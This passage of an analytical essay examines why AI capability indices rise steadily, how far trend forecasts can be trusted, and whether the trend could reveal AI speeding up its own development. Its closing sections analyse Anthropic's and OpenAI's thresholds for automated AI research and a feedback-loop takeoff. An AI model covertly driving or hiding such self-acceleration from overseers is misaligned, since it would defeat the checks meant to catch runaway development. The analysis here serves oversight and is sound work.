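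A little algebra makes the idea clearer. Rank the patterns from most to least common, and suppose that failing to learn the pattern at rank $r$ adds a loss proportional to $r^{-(1+a)}$. A model that has learned the $n$ most common patterns and none of the others has a remaining loss proportional to

$$\sum_{r>n} r^{-(1+a)}\approx\frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

With $a$ at 0.3, every tenfold increase in $n$ halves the remaining loss. The curve is smooth even though the model learns each pattern all at once. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) develops a model of this kind. It could explain why the total loss is predictable while individual abilities appear abruptly, but steady improvement over calendar time still requires steady growth in compute.

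A slowdown in compute would be a good test. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, companies will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced the longer runs, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. The leading companies' compute has also been growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue once they use most of what chipmakers produce.

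If the ECI kept rising at 14 points a year long after compute growth slowed, steady inputs could hardly be the main explanation. The rise would have to outlast the lag between slower compute growth and slower progress, which Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects to be perhaps two or three years.

Some evidence already weighs against the version of the explanation that considers only training compute. Ho notes that capabilities recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. A broader version that counts all spending still fits this evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. But the broader version is also much harder to refute, because some input is nearly always increasing at a fast-growing company.

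Steady progress may also be causing the steady growth in budgets, because investors and customers pay for progress.

### New methods as old ones run down

A method for improving models often gives large gains at first and smaller ones later. If a new method takes over each time the gains shrink, the total can keep rising at nearly the same rate.

Suppose each method eventually adds 20 points to an index, along an S-curve that takes about three years to go from 5% to 95% of its full gain. If a new method arrives every 18 months, the total rises by between 12.8 and 13.8 points a year, which would look like a straight line on a chart. If one method arrives nine months late, growth slows to about 7 points a year during the gap. The total therefore follows a straight line only if new methods both work and arrive on time.

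Amodei's essay describes one such succession. From 2020 to 2023, developers mainly scaled up pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale up reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, and because they had spent so little on it before, raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Beren Millidge similarly writes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that progress from 2022 to 2024 came largely from more parameters and data, and that reinforcement learning, new architectures and new optimizers have contributed more since then.

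The timing of a new method depends partly on the old one, which may have to advance far enough to make the new one work. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is no good behaviour to reinforce. Millidge argues that reinforcement learning took off once pretrained models were good enough to earn some reward on their own. Ho likewise thinks that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. Companies also have more reason to fund unproven ideas when the returns on the current method fall.

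The 2024 bend fits this explanation only in part. New methods evidently matter, but reasoning models made the ECI's line steeper rather than just continuing it. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that METR's time horizon also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The non-reasoning models in Epoch's data have improved by only 6 points a year, which could mean that the older method was yielding diminishing returns or that companies had moved their best people and most of their compute to reasoning models.

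A long period of steady progress without any important new method would count against this explanation. Such a period would be hard to identify in hindsight, because people can nearly always find some innovation at a convenient moment. For a fair test, forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a new method.

### Competition and release decisions

Companies may also keep the pace steady by reacting to one another. One that falls behind can spend more, hire a competitor's staff or copy its methods. When methods spread fast, the frontier doesn't depend much on one company's luck. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and by January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which Amodei says essentially replicated o1-preview.

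A less likely explanation is that companies aim for a particular rate of progress. If they did, a company that found a large compute multiplier could hit its target for less money and keep the savings. Amodei says companies instead spend all the savings on training smarter models, limited only by their financial resources. If so, the pace depends more on their budgets than on any target.

A company can make its progress look steadier than it is by choosing which models to release. Suppose Alder finishes a model every three months, and each has an even chance of being either 6 points better than its last release or no better. If Alder releases only the better ones, every release will be 6 points above the one before. The gap between releases will be three months half the time, six months a quarter of the time, and longer otherwise. Alder's models will improve by an average of 12 points a year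 whether or not it releases its failures. Releasing only the successes therefore makes the size of the steps look regular, but it can't create the trend or make the improvements arrive on schedule.

Something like this probably happens, and Meta's delay of Llama 4 Behemoth may be an example. At the level of the whole field, though, the steps aren't regular. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, the first four reasoning models to set an ECI record were:

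| Model | Release | ECI | Gain on the previous record | Days since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |

The gains and the intervals both vary considerably, although some of the variation comes from error in the individual scores. The line looks straight only over a longer period. Outsiders would need the scores of every serious training run, including cancelled runs, to find out how much selection matters within one company. If those scores rose as steadily as the released models' scores, selection would explain very little.

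### Smoothing by the measure

Logarithmic scales make big differences in the rate of improvement look small. Suppose compute grows 5× a year and software improves 10×, so effective compute grows 50× and an index rises by 14 points. If software progress halves to 5× the next year, effective compute still grows 25×, and the index rises by 11.5 points, only 2.5 less than the year before. Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini is 5 points wide, so nobody could be sure from one model that progress had slowed.

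Averaging over many evaluations hides more of the unevenness. Alder's forecasts for its five evaluations were typically off by about 12 points, but the errors happened to cancel almost exactly. If errors of that size were independent, the average would usually be off by about 5 points for five evaluations and less than 2 points for fifty. As with changes to the recipe, correlated errors remove most of the benefit. If the correlation is 0.2, perhaps because many of the tests involve coding, the average of fifty evaluations would again usually be off by about 5 points.

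A chart of the frontier also includes only the models that set records, so it can never go down. If four companies' best models each vary around the same trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the four has a standard deviation of only about 2.1. But counting only records can't produce a lasting rise by itself. If models weren't improving and each new score was a random draw, the first hundred models would set about five records and the hundredth would have only a 1% chance of setting one, so the chart would soon flatten.

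Some figures are regular only because they are averages over a long period. Andrej Karpathy, who started the code project that the speedrun grew out of, calculated that the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 in January 2026 (reported in Willison, 2026). This 600-fold fall averages about 2.5× a year, but the average would be the same if nearly all of the savings had come in a single year.

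If the measure caused most of the steadiness, the trend should disappear under a stricter measure. The evidence is mixed. METR's time horizon also rises fairly steadily, but only on a logarithmic scale. The pretraining loss curve bent sharply in OpenAI's data, and scores on single evaluations are much noisier than the indices. Still, the ECI showed a clear break in 2024, so its smoothing isn't strong enough to hide a large change of pace.

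### Moore's law and other technologies

Moore's law has a longer record on which to test these explanations. The steadiest part of that record looks at first like a target that the industry set for itself. From 1992, American chip companies published a joint roadmap, which later became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. It listed what each future generation of chips would require and by when, and marked in red the requirements that no known manufacturing method could meet. Lens makers and chemical makers could therefore prepare for the same generation without waiting for each other.

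The roadmap probably helped coordinate thousands of suppliers, but it can't explain the first 27 years of the trend. Moore's forecast may have served as an informal target before the roadmap existed. A target also doesn't make the work easier, and the industry had to spend more and more to meet this one. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady rate because research effort kept growing while each researcher contributed less to that rate. This strongly supports the importance of inputs, and it suggests that constant research effort would not have produced a constant rate of progress.

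Moore's 1975 analysis shows the limits of averaging. He attributed roughly 40% of the doublings since 1959 to better design, and he halved his forecast rate because that source was nearly exhausted. Many engineers had made separate improvements, but this one source was large enough for its loss to slow the overall trend. Later engineers kept the trend going partly by replacing one kind of transistor or manufacturing process with another, much as the explanation based on successive methods would predict.

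Other technologies give further support to the role of inputs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared formulas for predicting the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost depends on cumulative production $x$:

$$c = A\,x^{-w}$$

Here $A$ and $w$ are constants. A formula in which cost falls exponentially over time did nearly as well, because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If $x$ grows as $e^{gt}$, cost falls as $e^{-wgt}$, and the two formulas give the same curve. A steady trend over time may therefore result from steady growth in production, and would bend if that growth changed. AI progress could have the same relationship to compute or research effort, but these inputs have grown so regularly that it is hard to separate their effect from the passage of time.

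The comparison with chips fails in several ways. AI companies have no shared roadmap and keep most of their recipes secret, so they coordinate only loosely, by watching and copying one another. Chip designers could work towards a stated line width. AI developers can plan for a lower loss, but they often can't say which abilities will come with it. The inputs to AI are also growing at a pace that can't last nearly as long. Chip research took about four decades to grow 18-fold. OpenAI's staff would grow that much in just over four years at 2× a year, and training compute does so in less than two at 5× a year.

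### Which explanations fit AI best

Steady growth in inputs is the best-supported explanation for steady progress over calendar time. Small gains can average out only if developers keep making enough attempts, and new methods need money and compute to have much effect. The history of chips also supports this explanation. But growth in inputs doesn't explain well why the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024. Epoch fits a single growth rate to training compute for the whole period since 2020, and growth in newly sold chip capacity slowed from roughly 6× in 2023 to about 2.5× a year afterwards. The arrival of reasoning models is a much better explanation for the speedup.

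Averaging probably accounts for some of the steadiness between major changes of method, since the speedrun shows that many modest improvements can add up to a large one. It explains the long run less well, because a few changes may have supplied most of the gain from 2012 to 2023. Smoothing by the measure certainly reduces the scatter around the line, but it can't explain the slope. There is the least evidence about targets and release decisions, largely because companies seldom publish scores for models they don't release.

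## How far ahead can the trend be used to forecast?

If the recent slope holds, the best ECI score should reach about 182 in September 2027, give or take eight to ten points. Ten points is about eight months of progress at the current pace. The bigger risk is that the slope will change, as it did in 2024, and such changes are hard to predict from past scores. Even if we could forecast the index accurately, we still wouldn't know what a model with a score of 182 could do.

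### How errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of trend forecasts should be. They treat a technology as a random walk with drift, which means that each period it moves by an average step plus a random surprise:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In their work, $y$ is the logarithm of a technology's cost, but $y$ could also be an index value. The average step is $\mu$, and the surprise $n_t$ has standard deviation $K$.

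In a random walk, surprises are permanent because each step starts from wherever the last one ended. Someone who fits an ordinary straight line to scores over time instead treats a score above the line as luck and expects the next one to fall back towards it. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than the straight line on average, especially over short periods. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a one-time event that raised the whole line, which would be a permanent surprise.

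To make a forecast, take the average of the last $m$ steps and extend it $\tau$ steps ahead. The variance of the error is

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from new surprises that accumulate between now and the forecast date. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated slope, which throws the forecast off more the further the line extends. Once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover ($\tau > m$), the slope is the larger source of error.

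Forecasters also have to estimate $K$ from the same few steps, so the errors follow Student's t distribution, which allows for more large misses than the normal distribution does. Measured against the estimated $K$, the average squared error grows by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is about 1.04 with 50 steps and 3 with four.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 products and technologies and tested the method on the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors and Japanese beer. For each possible past year, they estimated the trend using only the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula predicts, but a typical error was about 1.4 times as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that surprises come in runs, with one unusually good year tending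 to follow another. A version of the formula that allows for this fitted the errors well.

The test slightly favored the method because Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, and a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had that record.

### The ECI in September 2027

The ECI frontier has had only four half-year steps since reasoning models arrived. All the values below come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 except the last, which comes from a later edition because GPT-6 Astra came out two days after that table.

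| End of | Best model so far | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 8.0 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 5.4 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 8.6 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 8.4 |

The average step is 7.6 points and $K$ is about 1.5. September 2027 is two steps ahead, so the forecast is $167+2\times7.6$, or about 182. Its standard error is $1.5\times\sqrt{2+4/4}$, or 2.6. With only four steps, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors each way instead of the usual two, which gives about 8 points. The same calculation for other dates gives:

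| Date | Forecast | 95% interval | Margin, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 175 | 169 to 180 | 4 |
| September 2027 | 182 | 174 to 190 | 7 |
| September 2028 | 197 | 184 to 211 | 11 |
| September 2031 | 243 | 215 to 271 | 22 |

These intervals are probably too narrow. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025, so readings taken in the middle of that month would have used o1's 142.7 instead and given a $K$ of 1.2. Changing the two March readings by 0.3 and 0.7 points, which is within the amount that Epoch's values drift between editions, can raise $K$ to 1.8 and the margin for September 2027 to about 10 points. Farmer and Lafond's correction for runs of surprises has about the same effect, if AI resembles their 53 technologies in this respect.

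It may not resemble them, because the ECI looks unusually steady. In their data, the yearly surprises in transistor prices were about half as large as the average yearly fall, while on the ECI they are about a seventh of the average yearly rise. If the ECI were as erratic as transistor prices, the standard error for September 2027 would be about 9 points instead of 2.6. The index might be steadier than any price because it averages many tests, or the four steps may have been similar by chance.

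Epoch AI makes its own forecast by fitting a straight line to the dates and scores of the record-setting reasoning models. The forecast for 1 January 2027 is about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The line reaches between 180 and 181 if extended to the end of September. This is a little lower than the random walk's 182, mainly because Epoch fitted the line before GPT-6 Astra came out. The random walk starts from that model's score, which was above the trend.

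Epoch's line has passed one small test. It was fitted to records up to June 2026 and gave 165.3 for 3 September, with an interval from 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. But the test covers only three months, and almost any plausible slope would have passed it.

### A change of slope

The formula assumes that the average step stays the same. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130, and the ECI had been rising by about 8 points a year. Extending that line would have given a forecast of about 148 for September 2026, 19 points too low. With the same $K$ and $m$ as above, the formula gives a standard error of less than 5 points for a forecast that far ahead.

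Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear cases of trends breaking, but they conclude that the breaks were neither common nor large enough to make forecasting useless. Their test errors include the effect of those breaks, while an interval calculated from four similar steps does not.

The earlier the slope changes, the larger the forecast error. If the slope halved tomorrow, the ECI would be 7.6 points below the forecast after one year, still inside the interval. It would fall out of the interval after about a year and a half and be 38 points below the forecast after five years. If the slope doubled instead, the ECI would rise above the interval within six months. Noise and a moderate slowdown therefore matter about equally for a one-year forecast. The interval in the table is nearly meaningless for a five-year forecast, because it describes only the noise around a slope that probably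 won't last that long.

Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of data on solar panel prices, which fell by about 10% a year, yet they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The AI trend covers only two years, so it would be odd to be more confident about AI progress in 2031.

Evidence from other technologies suggests that forecasting from compute instead of the date may not be much more accurate, although the forecast would then reflect a slowdown in compute. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that use the date with forecasts that use cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Using compute would help most if its growth changed sharply while its relationship to capability stayed the same, but the change in 2024 was mainly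 in that relationship.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

The statistics above describe a simple rule. Human forecasters can use more information than the rule does, but their record on AI is mixed. Most of their forecasts are about single benchmarks, which are harder to predict than an index.

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well the best models would do on several benchmarks by June 2022. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecasters expected 57% and the result was 68%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model reached 50.3%. The forecasters had considered both results very unlikely. Their forecasts were more accurate on two tests of image and video recognition. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the forecasters on MMLU and MATH, although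 nobody had recorded such predictions beforehand.

One participant later pointed out that the forecasting site limited how much uncertainty people could enter. That might explain the miss on MMLU, but the participant thought the MATH result would very likely have been a surprise anyway. The forecasters also had very little data to extrapolate from. Another reader recalled that the only MATH results at the time came from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and from GPT-3 without step-by-step reasoning.

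Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, reviewed a larger tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants narrowly beat chance and did worse than Metaculus users usually do on numerical questions, despite prize money. The review found no clear pattern in the biggest misses and no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those less than a year ahead. Most questions came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the tournament is weak evidence of how well people forecast once the trend was familiar.

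Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts from a survey with the actual results. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. It was too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark that Mythos Preview later saturated.

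Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a formula instead of a survey. They tested six methods on past results for 38 models. The method they used for their forecasts first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then predicts its benchmark score from that rating. Elo ratings come from people's comparisons of models' answers. In February 2025 they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the beginning of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because their method didn't account for the recent growth in compute used while answering. The forecast turned out to be too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about the best result at the time.

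Pimpale and colleagues also forecast 54% for agents whose tools and prompts have had little work. The 33-point gap between their two forecasts is far bigger than the error in the higher one. A forecast that doesn't specify the tools and prompts could therefore turn out right or wrong depending on who runs the test.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, mid-2022 (Steinhardt's tournament) | 57% | 68% |
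| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (survey) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 87% | about 81% |

The largest errors in this table are all underestimates, and some later evidence also suggests that forecasts have been too low. A forecaster wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that, by early March, their mid-January prediction of METR's time horizon for 2026 already looked clearly too conservative. By the middle of the year, a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, though the case was more ambiguous on closer inspection. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of AI experts and of people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was probably underestimating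 progress substantially.

Other forecasts clearly overestimated progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. When it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than the trend over long periods, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

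Adding a fixed amount to every forecast would be the wrong way to correct for the underestimates. Many of the underestimates probably happened because people didn't expect reasoning to help as much as it did, so they aren't independent evidence. Experts in other fields have also made errors in one direction for a long time because they were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, which were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They mention vested interest as one source of bias, and people who work at AI companies or invest in them could easily have a similar bias.

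### From an index value to a test score

Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. The same ECI can correspond to very different scores on different benchmarks. In one set of Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of 142 scored 78% on school-level competition mathematics and 19% on FrontierMath. A version of GPT-5 nano with an ECI three points lower scored 8% on FrontierMath.

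A good forecast of the index can therefore still give a vague forecast of a test score. For example, if a test has a difficulty of 180 and a steepness of 0.1 in the index's formula, a model with an ECI of 182 should score 55%. At the ends of the 95% interval, 174 and 190, it should score 35% and 73%. With a steepness of 0.2, the range is 23% to 88%. These ranges assume that the model does exactly as well on the test as its index value implies, which many models don't.

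New models also improve much more on some tasks than on others. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. A forecast based on the trend in the index could not have shown that robot control would improve so much more than software engineering.

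Distant forecasts are also harder to interpret. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so most of today's tests will no longer distinguish the best models when the ECI reaches 200. Most of the tests that will be used to measure models at that level don't exist yet. Someone could therefore forecast the value correctly without knowing which questions such a model could answer.

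### From a test score to work

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial in which six models attempted real tasks from the institute's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores. The result is evidence against the idea that a record ECI score means a model can do a professional's job, though Epoch is one small research institute and another employer might have found a model good enough.

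To predict from the trend when a model will have such an ability, a forecaster needs to know what index value it requires, and nobody knows that. Suppose a model could replace an Epoch researcher at some value between 180 and 220. At 15.2 points a year from the end of September 2026, the ECI reaches 180 in August 2027, 200 in late 2028 and 220 in spring 2030. Even if the trend is perfectly straight, the uncertainty about the threshold leaves a range of more than two and a half years for the date. If the job depends on abilities that the index hardly measures, there may be no single threshold.

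Reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that working out what the user wants is one of those abilities. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz describes the model as very good at extremely hard problems but very bad at this, and reports that most feedback on it was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with. Benchmarks usually state the task precisely, so a model can do well on them without being good at working out what a user wants. Reactions in the first days after a launch aren't very reliable, but these match complaints that Anthropic's staff made about Mythos Preview.

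Work also requires consistency. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have answered each question correctly about 91% of the time. If an analyst gets about one figure in eleven wrong, someone has to check all of them, and the checking may take as long as the work.

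Price matters too, and the ECI leaves it out. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI chose the settings, with Fable 5.2 at its most expensive, so the difference for a careful customer is probably smaller. But a company deciding whether to give a job to an AI model might care more about a tenfold fall in price than about another ten points on the index, and a forecast of the index alone would miss that fall.

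The real-world effect can also be larger than an index would suggest. Mythos Preview was only 5.8 points above the trend on Anthropic's index. But according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find such flaws. Some of the flaws were probably old ones that people had not looked for, so the rate may fall. Still, a forecaster would have needed to track hacking ability specifically to anticipate the spike.

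METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring ordinary work. By Epoch's rough conversion, it would grow about eightfold as the ECI rose from 167 to 182, but METR's current tasks can't measure horizons that long. The tasks are also mostly in software and have a clear score, and it isn't known how much more slowly the horizon would grow for messier work.

### Will the slope last?

The first argument for a slowdown is that training may become too expensive. If the cost of training a frontier model keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch estimates it has, the successor to a $1 billion run today will cost $43 billion in three years and more than $500 billion in five. Very few companies could pay $43 billion, and probably none could pay $500 billion without enormous revenue from earlier models.

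Power is a related limit. If chips do 1.5 times as many operations with the same energy each year, fivefold annual growth in compute takes 3.3 times as much energy each year. So far companies have spread some of this energy over longer training runs, but once it is no longer economical to lengthen runs, which Epoch expects around 2027, the power supply has to grow 3.3-fold a year. If a run draws half a gigawatt today, its equivalent three years later would draw about 18 gigawatts, roughly the output of 18 large nuclear reactors. Chip factories also take years to build, and AI companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips once they buy most of them.

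Data may also run short, because the amount of text people write doesn't grow fivefold each year. Developers can generate text with models and build tasks for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A data shortage might therefore first widen the gap between models' performance in mathematics or programming and their performance in everything else, while an index made up largely of checkable tests continues to rise.

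People who expect the trend to continue, or to steepen, can point out that there have always been such limits ahead. When the returns from pretraining diminished, developers got past that limit by building reasoning models, and the ECI then rose faster than before. Better models also bring in revenue, which pays for the next round of chips. If AI systems take over more of the research, progress in software could speed up enough to compensate for slower growth in compute.

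The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers or experiments are the bottleneck. A large supply of AI researchers would help a great deal if companies are short of good ideas and people to carry them out. But if companies are short of compute to test ideas at scale, AI researchers would mostly have to wait for it, as human researchers do, and a slowdown in compute would also slow software progress.

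The formula from the previous section, in which the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, gives a sense of how much is at stake. Assume that compute grows fivefold and software improves tenfold a year, and that together they produce the recent 14 points. Then, starting from 167 in September 2026:

| Compute growth per year | Software improvement per year | Points per year | ECI in September 2029 |
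|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 10× | 14 | 209 |
| 2× | 10× | 10.7 | 199 |
| 2× | 5× | 8.2 | 192 |
| 5× | 30× | 17.9 | 221 |
| 2× | 100× | 19.0 | 224 |

The software figures are guesses, and the formula may fail if a new method changes how effective compute relates to the index, as reasoning models seem to have done. But the table helps explain why the near future is easier to forecast. Large changes in the inputs change the slope only moderately, and the effect takes time to add up.

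The inputs are also partly fixed for the next year or two. Companies are already building many of the data centres they will use in 2027, and a slowdown in compute would take time to show up in the models. A sudden shortage of money, a war or a new law could still stop some of this construction.

The same inertia makes it hard to tell which view is right. After one year, the slowest row of the table gives an ECI of 175 and the fastest gives 186. Both are inside the 95% interval for an unchanged trend, so the ECI in September 2027 may be compatible with either view.

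## Can the trend reveal that AI is speeding up its own development?

The trend can reveal a large speed-up, but only after a delay and only if progress without AI's help would have stayed on the old line. If progress without AI's help is slowing, AI could be doing more and more of the research while the line stays straight. When the line bends, the scores don't show whether AI, a bigger budget or a good human idea caused it.

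Safety policies still use the trend as a baseline, because a feedback loop would show up as a departure from it. In such a loop, better models do more of the research, which produces even better models sooner. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that AI able to fully automate AI research might speed up software progress about tenfold. It lists several factors that might limit the speedup, including diminishing returns and the cost of experiments, but finds none of them decisive.

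A feedback loop might be hard to see at first. Suppose the ECI rises by 7.6 points every half-year, with random variation of about 1.5 points. AI help then adds an extra half point in one half-year, and that extra gain grows 1.5 times each half-year after that. It is 2.5 points in the fifth half-year, which could still be luck, and 3.8 in the sixth, which probably isn't. By the eighth it is 8.5 points, which more than doubles the original pace, so anyone watching the trend would have had about a year's warning.

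The factor of 1.5 is the strength of the feedback. Feedback can exist without causing runaway growth. At a strength of 0.5, each extra gain would be smaller than the last, and together they would add up to only one point, too little to notice.

### The thresholds

Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's example of such a speedup is a doubling of the pace, or roughly two years of progress in one. On Anthropic's index, that would mean about 28 points a year instead of 14.

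The August 2026 Risk Report describes this as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" due to the automation of AI research. Anthropic concluded that it had not reached this point but was less confident of that than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026).

Anthropic regards a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning. It most fears AI-driven research producing the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold scale-up within a year, according to the report as quoted by Mowshowitz. But the warning may not come very early. If effective compute normally grows 50-fold a year, which is a guess, doubling the pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 2,500-fold growth, which is already within that range.

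The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of this pace would be an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

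In Epoch's data, o3 scored 4.4 points higher than o1. Gaining that much every four weeks would be about 57 points a year, four times the current pace. OpenAI's highest level therefore requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold, although OpenAI's lower level could apply well before an index showed any acceleration.

### Anthropic's argument from the trend

Anthropic's reasoning goes roughly like this:

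1. If AI were greatly speeding up research, Anthropic's models would improve faster than before.
2. If the index shows no acceleration, then AI is probably not causing a large one.
3. If the index does show acceleration, the cause could also be more staff, better tools, more compute or a human discovery, so Anthropic has to investigate.
4. It also has to ask whether a jump in models' capabilities means that later progress will be faster.

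The trend is meant to help rule out a speed-up, and Anthropic doesn't claim that a bend in it proves one. Anthropic also distinguishes productivity from progress. If returns to research diminish, doubling the staff or the code each person writes should make progress much less than twice as fast.

In April the index bent upwards at Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could no longer rely on there being no bend. It gave four reasons for thinking that the bend was not the result of AI doubling the pace of development.

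### Who produced the jump?

Anthropic says its most direct evidence comes from interviews with the people responsible for the gains it could identify. They said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic gave outside reviewers some more detail but published almost none because the research is sensitive. It admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public.

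The interviews are decent evidence that no AI model had the key idea, but weaker evidence of how quickly people tested and built on it. If Claude wrote the code for every experiment, researchers may have reached the idea months earlier than they would have alone, and could still truthfully describe it as theirs. Tracing the result of a full training run to particular changes is also hard, and Anthropic's claim covers only the gains it could identify.

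Anthropic's next point is about timing. Any acceleration that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, so even if AI caused the bend, the model it implicates is not Mythos Preview. This is correct about cause and effect, but it isn't reassuring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the reasoning is backward. If weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause an even larger one. (Redwood Research considers this a minor to moderate problem with the card.)

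Anthropic also checked claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions in its first weeks of internal use. The contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

Anthropic notes that this check has a selection bias because it covered only claims that the model had done something impressive. Nobody systematically looked for contributions that staff had overlooked. The check would also miss the effect of a model saving 200 engineers an hour a day, which might matter more than a single discovery.

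The remaining reason, which concerns productivity, and the check on early claims are both about what Mythos Preview might do for its successors. Only the interviews bear directly on what caused the jump. The later models returned to roughly the old slope, which fits a one-off human advance quite well but would also fit a one-off gain that AI had helped people find.

### Four times the productivity

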